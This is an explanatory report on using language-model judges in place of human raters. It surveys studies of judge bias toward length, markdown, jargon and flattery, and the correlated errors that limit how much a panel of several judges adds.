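# Using AI models in place of human raters: judge bias, agreement with people, and calibration against human labels

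## What a model judge does and what it is supposed to measure

A model judge is an AI model, usually a large language model, that grades the output of another AI model. It takes a question, an answer and marking instructions and returns a score, or it compares two answers and picks the better one. Human raters used to do most of this work, and their verdicts are still the usual standard for checking a judge. But judges and people disagree, and part of the disagreement is systematic, so collecting more verdicts from the judge doesn't remove it.

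Developers began replacing human raters with model judges to save money and time. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes human rating as slow and expensive, with raters who often disagree, and considers these problems worst when a developer needs grades constantly, during training or for a large public leaderboard. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE score a translation or summary by fixed rules against a reference text. They cost almost nothing, but they need the reference and handle open-ended writing badly. A language model can apply written criteria for a good answer to any number of answers.

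### Forms of judging

A model judge can score one answer on its own or compare two. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a prompt for each. In the scoring prompt, which lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, the judge must give a whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. In the comparison prompt, the judge must pick the better answer and may declare a tie only if the two are "truly indistinguishable". Comparison suits small differences that are hard to express as a score, but it doesn't show how good either answer is, since the better of two bad answers still wins.

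Scoring answers individually and comparing them in pairs can give contradictory results. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when it sees them side by side. The paper adds that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C will not always prefer A to C.

Many evaluations break quality down into a rubric, a list of separate criteria. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes how this works for GDP.pdf, a benchmark of 100 tasks on long professional documents with 1,275 criteria. The model GPT-5.6 Luna judges each criterion in a separate call. It receives the task, the answer and one criterion, but not the document, so it cannot check claims against the source. The headline score is the share of attempts that pass every criterion.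 Surge AI, which made the benchmark, uses a different judge and feeds in the documents differently, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

A rubric may still not determine which answer is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about how to get to campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B picks one way and stays within twelve words. The rubric has a criterion for each of these four features, so each answer passes two. With weights of 0.35 on each of A's criteria and 0.15 on each of B's, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. The rubric permits both weightings, so a judge that names a winner has filled in the missing weights itself, and its output doesn't show this. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight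 models exact criterion scores and an explicit rule to withhold a verdict in such conflicts. With step-by-step reasoning off, the models named a winner anyway in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases. With reasoning on, models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments, but reasoning can't recover a trade-off that the rubric's author never stated.

A reward model learns from examples instead of written instructions. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, and it learns to give the preferred answer a higher number. They mainly use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that, unlike a prompted judge, a reward model usually gives no explanation and its training data fix its criteria. A user can quickly rewrite a prompted judge's criteria,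 but its verdicts may also shift with the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers.

All of these judges work from the material they are given. You et al. use the term "agent-as-a-judge" only for systems that run checks before deciding, such as rerunning code, opening files or looking up a source.

### Win rates and ratings

A win rate is the share of paired comparisons that one system wins. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on digital work from 44 occupations, experts judged 47.6% of the work by the model Claude Opus 4.1 to be as good as or better than a human professional's (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). That figure includes ties, and it is worth checking whether any other win rate does too.

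A win rate also depends on the opponent. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for this by giving every system a single strength. In the form that *DSArena* (2026) describes, strengths are positive numbers, and a system with strength a beats one with strength b with probability a / (a + b). Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The odds are 3 to 2 in both pairings, so the strengths of A, B and C are in the ratio 9 to 6 to 4. The model then predicts that A beats C in 9 out of 13 comparisons, or about 69%, even if A and C were never compared directly.

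With many systems and noisy results, a program searches for the strengths that make the observed outcomes most probable. *SciArena* (2025) does this with a logistic regression on all comparisons at once, in effect counting a tie as half a win for each side. The chess Elo system instead updates ratings after each game, so its results can depend on the order of the games. Leaderboards often convert Bradley–Terry strengths to an Elo-like scale. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026) multiplies the logarithm of a strength by 400 / ln 10, about 174, so a 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of 70 points. Predicted wins depend only on the gaps between ratings, so *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on a French comparison site, can set the average rating at 1000 without changing any of them.

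Li and colleagues describe intransitive verdicts, which can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A single strength score for each system cannot represent such a cycle.

Leaderboard ratings are calculated the same way whether people or models vote, so the ratings alone don't show which kind of voter was used. On the public site Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site fits a Bradley–Terry model to their votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) defines a vote as the choice of "a human or judge".

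### Where judges take the place of people

In benchmark grading, the judge often has an answer key. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 difficult questions with known answers, and Artificial Analysis uses GPT-5.6 Luna to decide whether each response matches the key. This takes little judgment, so the model and a careful human should rarely disagree. The grader can still affect scores, however. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several evaluations in August, scores rose slightly, which the company attributed to "improved grading robustness".

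A judge that replaces the voters on a leaderboard has a harder task, because there is no answer key. For GDPval (Patwardhan et al.), OpenAI had professionals from the relevant occupation compare unlabelled pieces of work, which took more than an hour per comparison on average. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. OpenAI does not regard the grader as a full substitute for the experts. Artificial Analysis runs GDPval's 220 public tasks as GDPval-AA, with models as the only voters. It draws one judge from a panel of three for each comparison and fits a Bradley–Terry model that also accounts for the quality of each judge. The resulting ratings predict the experts' votes only to the extent that the panel votes like the experts.

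Judges also stand in for human raters inside experiments, as in AlpacaFarm, an early project that simulated raters with language models. The rest of the experiment then treats the judge's labels as correct. A source of labels used this way, whether a group of people or a model, is called an oracle. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as its "gold-standard" judge. This model labelled the training data for smaller judges, then graded the language models trained with those judges. Using the same judge throughout keeps the goal constant, but the results measure agreement with gpt-oss-120b and don't show how people would have voted.

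The reference labels used to test a judge sometimes come partly from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rates code directories from 1 to 5. Senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 test cases and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39. Wahi concedes that this puts a model "in the ground-truth position", the arrangement the paper argues against, but explains that the alternative was to have no benchmark.

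A judge prompt tuned on the 15 human-scored directories matched 12 of their scores exactly (80%). On all 54 directories it matched 28 (51.9%), so it matched 16 of the 39 that a model had labelled (41%). Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the prompt had adapted to the few cases used for tuning. This is plausible, but the model's labels may also be wrong. The labelling model learned from the same 15 directories, and the paper reports no check of it on any others. Since no engineer scored the remaining 39, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from the judge and how much from the labels. The paper later calls all 54 repositories "expert-labeled", even though a model labelled most of them.

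### The target quantity

The target quantity of an evaluation is the number it is meant to estimate, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that people would accept. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme from the social sciences for defining and measuring such quantities. Researchers narrow a broad concept to an explicit definition, build an instrument that fits the definition, and then measure. Their example is text that demeans social groups. The annotators could be sociolinguists, members of those groups or crowdworkers, and each would bring something different to the task. Wallach and colleagues treat the choice of annotators as part of the instrument. When a model judge replaces people, the choice of which people it replaces arguably belongs in the definition, because "what people would accept" means little until those people are specified.

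A model judge could aim to match the ratings of these particular raters, but those ratings may carry over poorly to other people. Pan and colleagues show this with MultiPref, a dataset in which several people rate the same pairs of answers. They used a simple rule to predict a rater's overall choice from that rater's own scores on separate criteria, and it predicted the opposite choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When the rule used the other raters' average scores instead, that rate rose to 28.8%.

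A judge may instead be meant to estimate what most people would say, and it can do this better than it can predict any single rater's answer. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge came closer to the group's average rating than most of the individual participants did. It tracked that average about as well as the mean rating of two randomly chosen participants. The group included only the people in that study, so extending the result to "most people" requires an argument that they are typical.

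A judge's ratings can also be compared with what is actually correct. One program in Wahi's collection reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and the human expert gave it 1. A test can establish whether such a program crashes under load, regardless of what raters think. Human labels can also be wrong. In the same project, a fault in the data import reversed some contract reviewers' decisions, so an agent lost marks for correctly flagging missing tax clauses. Other items may have no single correct rating, a problem that *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) treats as common.

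Whether a judge's verdict is an error depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. If most readers would accept a fluent but false answer, a judge that rejects it has made an error if its job is to predict what readers would accept, but not if its job is to check facts.

### A narrow interval around the wrong number

Suppose a chatbot has produced 10,000 answers and a judge passes 66% of them. People would have passed 60%, which is the rate the judge is meant to estimate. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies between samples of the same size. For a share p of n items it is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.66 × 0.34 / 10,000), or 0.47 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 65.1% to 66.9%. About 95% of intervals built this way from repeated samples would contain the judge's long-run pass rate. The human rate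 is almost 13 standard errors below the judge's 66%. A million answers would narrow the interval to between 65.9% and 66.1%, but would not bring it any closer to the human rate.

The six-point gap is judge bias, a systematic difference between the judge's verdicts and people's. It is a net figure, because the judge may pass some answers that people reject and fail others that they accept, and these errors partly cancel. A judge with no bias in its pass rate can therefore still be wrong about many individual answers. Rater noise, unlike bias, has no fixed direction. It occurs when two raters disagree about the same answer, or when one rater marks it differently on another day, and it tends to average out as labels accumulate.

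If people labeled a random 100 of the answers and passed 60, the standard error would be 4.9 points and the confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70%. That interval is wide, but the typical error is still smaller than the judge's, which stays at 6.0 points however many answers it grades.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that its intervals apply to a wider population only if the test items are a representative sample of it. Many evaluations don't produce a correct interval at all. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines treat the judge's outputs as the truth or adjust them using rules of thumb, such as rewording the prompt several times. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that a reliable correction requires a set of human labels. The cheapest way to get one is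 to have people label a small part of the items the judge evaluates, called a human slice.

### Shared bias

In this report, a shared bias is a preference that many models have and that human raters lack or hold less strongly. The standard example is a preference for longer answers. Suppose people prefer them slightly and model judges prefer them strongly. If the judges are supposed to measure what people would accept, only the excess over the human preference is an error. If they are supposed to measure correctness, the whole preference is an error, and comparing the judges with human raters will not reveal the part that people share.

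*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gives a rough measure of such a surplus. Three model judges and 151 people rated how wordy the responses of 25 models were. The judges' ratings correlated with the word count at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the people's at 0.44. Part of this gap comes from rater noise, which lowers correlations. Contreras puts the reliability of the human wordiness ratings at only 0.31. The usual correction, dividing by the square root of the reliability, raises the people's correlation to about 0.79, which is still below the judges' but much closer to it.

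Adding more judges does not correct a bias that they all share. Contreras makes this objection to standard safeguards such as panels of judges and checks that the judges agree with one another. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, averaging more human raters brought the result substantially closer to the population's mean rating, but averaging several model judges brought only modest gains, perhaps because models are less independent of one another than people are. In an example from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two human raters both placed an essay's grammar at level 2 of 5, while all five judges placed it at level 1. The raters may have been comparing the essay with the work of other language learners, whereas the judges had only the written level descriptions. It is also possible that the judges mark down small errors too heavily, and the data are consistent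 with either explanation.

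## How length and style sway judges and people differently

Contreras found that model judges' ratings of wordiness follow the word count more closely than people's ratings do. These ratings don't show whether a judge rewards length. Researchers have to look at the judge's choices to find that out, and they need people's choices on the same answers to tell whether it rewards length too much.

### Two ways to measure a style preference

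One method is to have a language model rewrite an answer with more of one feature, such as bullet points or technical terms, and then have judges and people choose between the two versions. Researchers call these counterfactual pairs. Both versions have roughly the same content, so a consistent preference is good evidence that the feature caused the choice. But rewriting never isolates the feature perfectly. A longer version may include an extra detail, and a more technical one may be more precise. The measured effect also depends on how much padding or jargon the model added, which may be more than ordinary answers contain.

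The other method is regression on natural comparisons, which are pairs of answers that different systems wrote in the normal course of things. Researchers measure features of both answers, such as length, and fit a formula that predicts the winner from the differences. This is often a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms, in which the log-odds that A beats B equal the difference in the two systems' strengths plus, for each feature, a coefficient times the difference in that feature. This method describes answers as they really occur, and one fit can cover many features, but it can't establish cause. Longer answers may win because they are more thorough, and if the regression has no measure of thoroughness, the length coefficient will include its effect. Fitting the same regression to people's choices and a judge's choices on the same pairs helps, but a gap between the two length coefficients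 could still mean that the judge gives thoroughness more weight than people do.

Natural comparisons and controlled rewrites can give opposite results about what people prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case for jargon. The researchers examined 2,500 natural comparisons from the training data of several reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. When the researchers rewrote answers to differ mainly in jargon, people chose the version with more of it only 20.9% of the time. They suggest that a feature is easier to notice in isolation than when it is mixed with other qualities, as it is in natural answers. For example, technical terms often accompany expertise, so people may have been choosing the expertise.

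### A measure that starts from human choices

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, introduced the first formal measure of verbosity bias that uses human choices as its baseline. In their first experiment, Vicuna-7B, a small chat model, wrote 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii, and GPT-4 compared pairs of them in both orders. When the lengths differed greatly, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. That could be a bias, but Vicuna's longer answers could also have been better, which is why the measure needed a human baseline.

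For the second experiment they turned to HH-RLHF, a public dataset of paired conversations with an AI assistant in which a person has marked the more helpful one. Their measure is the difference between two error rates:

verbosity bias = P(judge disagrees | person chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | person chose the longer)

A score of zero means the judge disagrees with people equally often whether they preferred the shorter or the longer conversation. A positive score means it disagrees more often when they preferred the shorter one. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

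Saito and colleagues note that the measure records which conversation is longer but not by how much. If a judge agrees with people when the lengths differ greatly and disagrees when they are close, and does so equally whether people prefer the longer or the shorter conversation, its score will be near zero even though length clearly affects its accuracy. The researchers recommend plotting agreement against length difference alongside the score.

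Rater noise can also produce a positive "verbosity bias" score between people with the same taste for length. Suppose two people each independently choose the longer conversation 70% of the time. The second disagrees 70% of the time when the first chooses the shorter one, and 30% of the time when the first chooses the longer one. The second person's verbosity bias is the difference, 0.40. Real raters have more in common than that, so the figure would be lower, but it stays above zero whenever raters usually favour length and sometimes disagree. People did tend to favour longer conversations in HH-RLHF, so 0.328 probably overstates how far GPT-4's preference for length exceeds theirs. The dataset has only one label per pair, so a second person's score can't be calculated for comparison.

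### Five features in rewritten pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared judges and people on five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (many general statements in place of a few specific ones). For each pair, GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to add a feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. They paired the two rewrites, rather than the original answer and one rewrite, because rewriting tends to change things nobody asked for, such as the tone. When both versions are rewrites, these side effects appear in both and largely cancel out.

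Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. For sycophancy, Bharadwaj and colleagues generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they mostly used human-written questions about language-processing research. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because many required expert knowledge, so the human baseline for vagueness comes from raters who knew what was being tested.

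The paper defines two measures. For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the judge prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let hᵢ be the same for the human majority. Over N pairs:

skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Skew is the share of pairs in which the judge favours the feature, and it should match people's skew, (1/N) Σ hᵢ. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the judge and the human majority disagree, and ideally it is zero.

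Four reward models trained on the same preference data chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs on average, while people chose it in 33.7%, so the models and people must have disagreed on at least 26% of pairs. They can also disagree on many pairs when they favour a feature at similar rates. The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected from random choices.

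Miscalibration was lowest for structure, at about 13%, and above 50% for both vagueness and jargon. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often. Without that human baseline, structure would look like the strongest bias of the five. Averaged over all five features, the reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The average correlation between the difference in a feature and the choice between the two answers was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, so on the whole the model favored answers with more of these features, while people mildly disfavored them.

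Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three general language models as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models chose the flattering version in about 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. The reward models did not choose it more often than people did, so a finding about one kind of judge may not apply to another.

Part of the 39.4% must be rater noise. Excluding pairs without a clear majority, the paper's agreement figures imply that the three raters were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Three other raters could easily have reached a different majority on many of the remaining pairs, so even an excellent judge would show considerable miscalibration on these two features. The skews are more reliable because they average over all the pairs. Rater noise can pull people's skew towards 50%, but it can't explain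 why they chose the longer version only a third of the time.

The reward models may have learned these preferences from their training data. When only one of two answers in that data was structured, people chose the structured one 65.5% of the time, and a model can overgeneralise from such a preference. Consistent with this explanation, retraining the models on counterfactual pairs that penalise the features lowered average miscalibration to 32.5%. All of the questions were in English and single-turn, and flattery might work differently in longer conversations.

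### Judges differ from one another

The reward models in that study share their training data, so it is not surprising that their preferences are similar. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five language models from four companies on length and found that some leaned towards longer answers and others towards shorter ones. The test used 50 pairs, each with a short answer averaging 64 words and a longer one averaging 178. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longer answers, with instructions to elaborate without adding facts. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter one. The scores were −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, −0.04 for GPT-4o, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B.

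On 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 means that Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer in six more pairs than it chose the longer one. That margin is small enough that it may have no preference. The difference between Claude and Llama is much harder to attribute to chance. In 16 of the pairs, the answer meant to be an expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these by actual length, so the original counted as the longer answer.

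A second test paired 25 thorough answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length. All five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so those that didn't favour padding could still recognise when a longer answer was more complete.

The prompt's wording also affected the scores. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from −0.12 to +0.06, and a prompt that combined reasoning with a rubric raised it to +0.14. GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and +0.28 with the same prompts, respectively. A length preference measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for the same model with another. No people chose between these pairs, so the scores show how the judges differ but not which is closest to human preferences.

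Soumik collected a small human baseline for formatting. Two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. They chose markdown 57% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. The human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so it is somewhat uncertain whether Llama favours markdown more than people do, but Claude and the two Geminis clearly do. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, which suggests that the format mattered little to them. Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favoured markdown even though it did not favour longer answers under the basic prompt, so a judge's preference on one aspect of style is a poor predictor of its preference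 on another.

### Regression with people and judges on the same votes

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, fitted regressions to the choices of people and four open-weight judges, using 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where researchers vote on AI answers that cite papers to address scientific questions. The regressions account for which systems wrote the answers and let effects vary by subject and type of question. The paper reports how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead in a feature grows by one standard deviation.

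Length had an effect of −1.2 points on people (95% interval −3.4 to +1.0), so they showed no clear preference either way. The effect was +10.1 points for Llama 3.3-70B, +11.1 for Gemma 3 and +9.4 for Qwen3. It was zero for Skywork-Critic, the only one of the four models trained specifically to compare answers. Telling the judges to ignore length hardly helped, as each still gave the same verdict in at least 97% of cases.

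People's votes are noisier than a judge's, and noise shrinks every effect in such a regression, so it could explain part of these gaps. The other features offer a rough check. People favoured answers with a wider spread of sources by 1.8 points and answers with more unique content by 4.2, while the three judges that favoured longer answers showed effects about three to four times as large on both. If people shared those judges' preference for length and noise had shrunk it by the same factor, their measured effect would still be between +2 and +4 points, above the top of the interval that Hou and colleagues found. The judges' excess preference for length therefore looks real.

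More citations lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by people by 3.5 points. Llama's penalty was similar, at 2.1 points, while Gemma and Qwen had no significant preference. Skywork-Critic, which matched people best on length, penalised extra citations by 12.8 points, so choosing it for its neutrality on length would have meant accepting a much larger distortion on citations. Some of these differences may arise because the human voters could open the cited sources and the judges couldn't.

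### Cases where people favour length more

On ResearchQA, by contrast, Hou and colleagues found that length swayed people more than it swayed the judges. In 169 usable comparisons, made by annotators with PhD-level training, the length effect was +21.4 points for people, +9.1 for Llama, +11.2 for Gemma and +5.9 for Qwen. The sample is small, but the interval for people runs from about 14 to 29 points, so this is not a chance result.

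Length may not be the whole explanation, however. The same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote every pair in ResearchQA, and the regression doesn't control for which model wrote which answer. If one model's answers were both longer and better, their quality would show up as a length effect. The judges saw the same answers, so this would explain the gap only if people recognised the difference in quality better than the judges did. That is possible, and Hou and colleagues offer no explanation for the contrast with SciArena beyond differences in the raters, the set-up and the answers compared.

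An older study also found that people favored longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had native speakers compare answers in ten Indian languages, with three people on each of 21,690 pairs, and gave the same pairs to GPT-4. When the longer answer had 40 to 100 more words, GPT-4 picked it about 60% of the time, and people picked it slightly more often. Beyond 100 words the preference weakened for both, which Watts and colleagues suspect is because the models of the time produced gibberish when they wrote at length in these languages. Their analysis doesn't adjust for which model wrote the answer, so it can't separate a preference for length from a preference for the models that wrote more. This limitation applies equally to people and to GPT-4, so the result is still a reason not to assume that judges always favor length more than people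 do.

### Figures and pages against files and tool calls

*DSArena* (2026) analyzes 2,038 votes from a site where users submit a data-analysis task and choose between two reports by AI systems without knowing which system wrote which. When word count was considered alone, each standard deviation increase multiplied a report's odds of winning by 1.28. In a regression that included nine features at once, that factor dropped to 0.81, with an interval that includes 1. Figures, tables and running time kept their positive effects, with factors of 1.68, 1.58 and 1.59. Long reports seem to have won because they contained charts and tables and came from more extensive analyses, not because they had more words.

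Three judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro) then voted on 500 of the same pairs. The table shows how often people and judges chose the report with more of each feature, or with the shorter running time. These are plain selection rates without any regression, so they don't separate the effects of overlapping features. A tool call is a step in which the system runs code or uses another program.

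| Feature | People | Average of three judges | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% | +13.0 |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% | +11.3 |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% | +6.3 |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% | −6.8 |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% | −7.3 |

People favored long, visual reports more than the judges did, although the gap for word count was only 2.9 points. The judges gave more credit than people did for files and tool calls, which reflect how much work the system did. Both usually chose the slower analysis, the judges more often than people.

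The two largest gaps, for figures and pages, may be smaller on the site as a whole. Across all 2,038 votes, people chose the report with more figures in only 57.2% of pairs and the one with more pages in 50.4%. The rates among the 500 are much higher, which chance can hardly explain, so the sample must differ from the rest of the votes in some way. For files and tool calls, people's rates in the sample are within four points of those in the full set.

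The researchers also looked at 37 pairs in which, according to the judges, one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these pairs and people in 41%. Because the judges themselves decided which report was more correct, this doesn't prove that people voted for errors. It does fit the judges' explanations of their choices, in which they stressed validation and statistical support. The judges undervalue good figures if the goal is to measure what users prefer, but users' votes may be the worse guide to sound analysis.

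### Noticing a feature and caring about it

Judges could favour different styles because they perceive the answers differently or because they care about different things. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by asking 21 judges about 50,013 pairs of answers. The judges picked which answer was better overall and which had more of a particular attribute, for 87 attributes such as detail, clarity and humour. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of an attribute. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two answers about home workouts was better. All 19 considered the second more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight considered the first more insightful.

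The 85.9% figure excludes two judges whose attribute verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers; with all 21 judges, it is 83.6%. The 85.9% figure also counts only verdicts that stayed the same in both orders, which probably raises it. Agreement was much lower on some of the attributes that matter most. When overall verdicts differed, judges agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random verdicts, so differences in how judges perceive the answers still matter for correctness. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 hand-picked cases, with 92.8% agreement on attributes and 57.6% on the winner.

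Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gives to each attribute by predicting its overall choices from attribute verdicts. The weights were stable across different halves of the data but differed considerably between judges (average correlation 0.61). They still differed when every judge's weights were estimated from the same set of attribute verdicts. This helps explain how Llama and Claude Sonnet 4 could respond so differently to padding in Soumik's test even if both could tell which answer was more padded.

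How much a judge should reward verbosity also depends on which labels it is meant to match. Wordier answers tended to be preferred in Nectar, a dataset whose preference labels come from AI models, but rejected in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmark criteria. A judge tuned to either dataset would reward length wrongly on the other. Neither dataset's labels come from people, so matching them wouldn't show that the judge rewards length as people do.

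## Preferences that models share with one another

Model judges differ in how much they favor length or markdown, but they also make many of the same mistakes. When several judges agree, they may all be right or may share a flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of judges with independent errors.

### Errors on the same items

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven developers on ChaosNLI, a collection of short language problems. In the main set, MNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each problem, and Kohli counted the majority's label as correct. On 1,000 of these problems, each judge was wrong 28% to 36% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the problems, when fewer than one would be expected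 if their errors were independent.

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 problems, and that label was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If the judges' errors were independent, the figure would be about 0.02%. Unanimous labels were still more accurate than split votes, since the majority vote was right only 63.1% of the time when the judges disagreed.

Hard problems could produce this pattern even if the models had nothing in common. Kohli tested this by simulating independent judges with the real judges' error rates on easy, medium and hard problems, measuring difficulty by how much people disagreed. The simulated panel's majority vote was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% with ten levels instead of three. But problems that people find easy can still be hard for models, so the test doesn't rule out every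 kind of shared difficulty. The errors on problems that all nine judges missed also skewed toward one label. Of those wrong answers, 51% were "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of the full set.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested whether a judge with a different design makes different mistakes. The researchers compared three language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of graded ratings, 84 in all, and found that 242 of the language models' 252 verdicts on those items (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Judges that all mark harshly would often give the same wrong answers anyway, so the researchers also calculated how much repetition to expect, based on how often each judge gave that wrong answer on other items with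 the same criterion and human label. The expected rate was 50.3%. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, 86.5% of the verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with an expected 47.9%.

Some of these errors may be defensible. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. On all seven sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On ratings of assistant replies, for example, average agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rater noise could also cause this gap, since it lowers only the agreement with the labels. The repeated confident errors are harder to explain by rater noise, at least on items where the raters were unanimous.

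The researchers suggest several causes but say they can't tell from their data which are responsible. Models may have learned similar habits from similar training data. They may all read instructions literally, be reluctant to give top marks, or miss conventions that the raters knew but the written criteria left out. Models also learn from one another's outputs. For example, the Decider's training code uses a model from the same family as one of the three judges to label synthetic examples. However, the Decider avoided one of the shared failures. On a set of learners' essays, the language models matched the level assigned by humans only 14% to 30% of the time, while the Decider matched it 51.0% of the time in one of its formats. A human rater matched the other raters 51.4% of the time. The researchers can't explain why the Decider did better.

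### What a panel of judges is worth

A common safeguard is to average the verdicts of several judges. How much this helps depends on the correlation between their errors. Suppose each of n judges has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two judges correlate at r. The variance of their average is then s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent judges has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

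m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391 between the nine judges, which made them equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent judges. If more judges are added and the average correlation r stays the same, the equivalent number rises toward 1/r, here about 2.56, but never exceeds it.

| Judges | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
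| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The last column is close to what *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found in practice. It tested 32 models from ten providers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 problems from each of three ChaosNLI sets. By the formula above, the panel was worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 independent judges on the three sets, which implies correlations between 0.43 and 0.49. On MNLI, all 32 models got the same 38 problems wrong.

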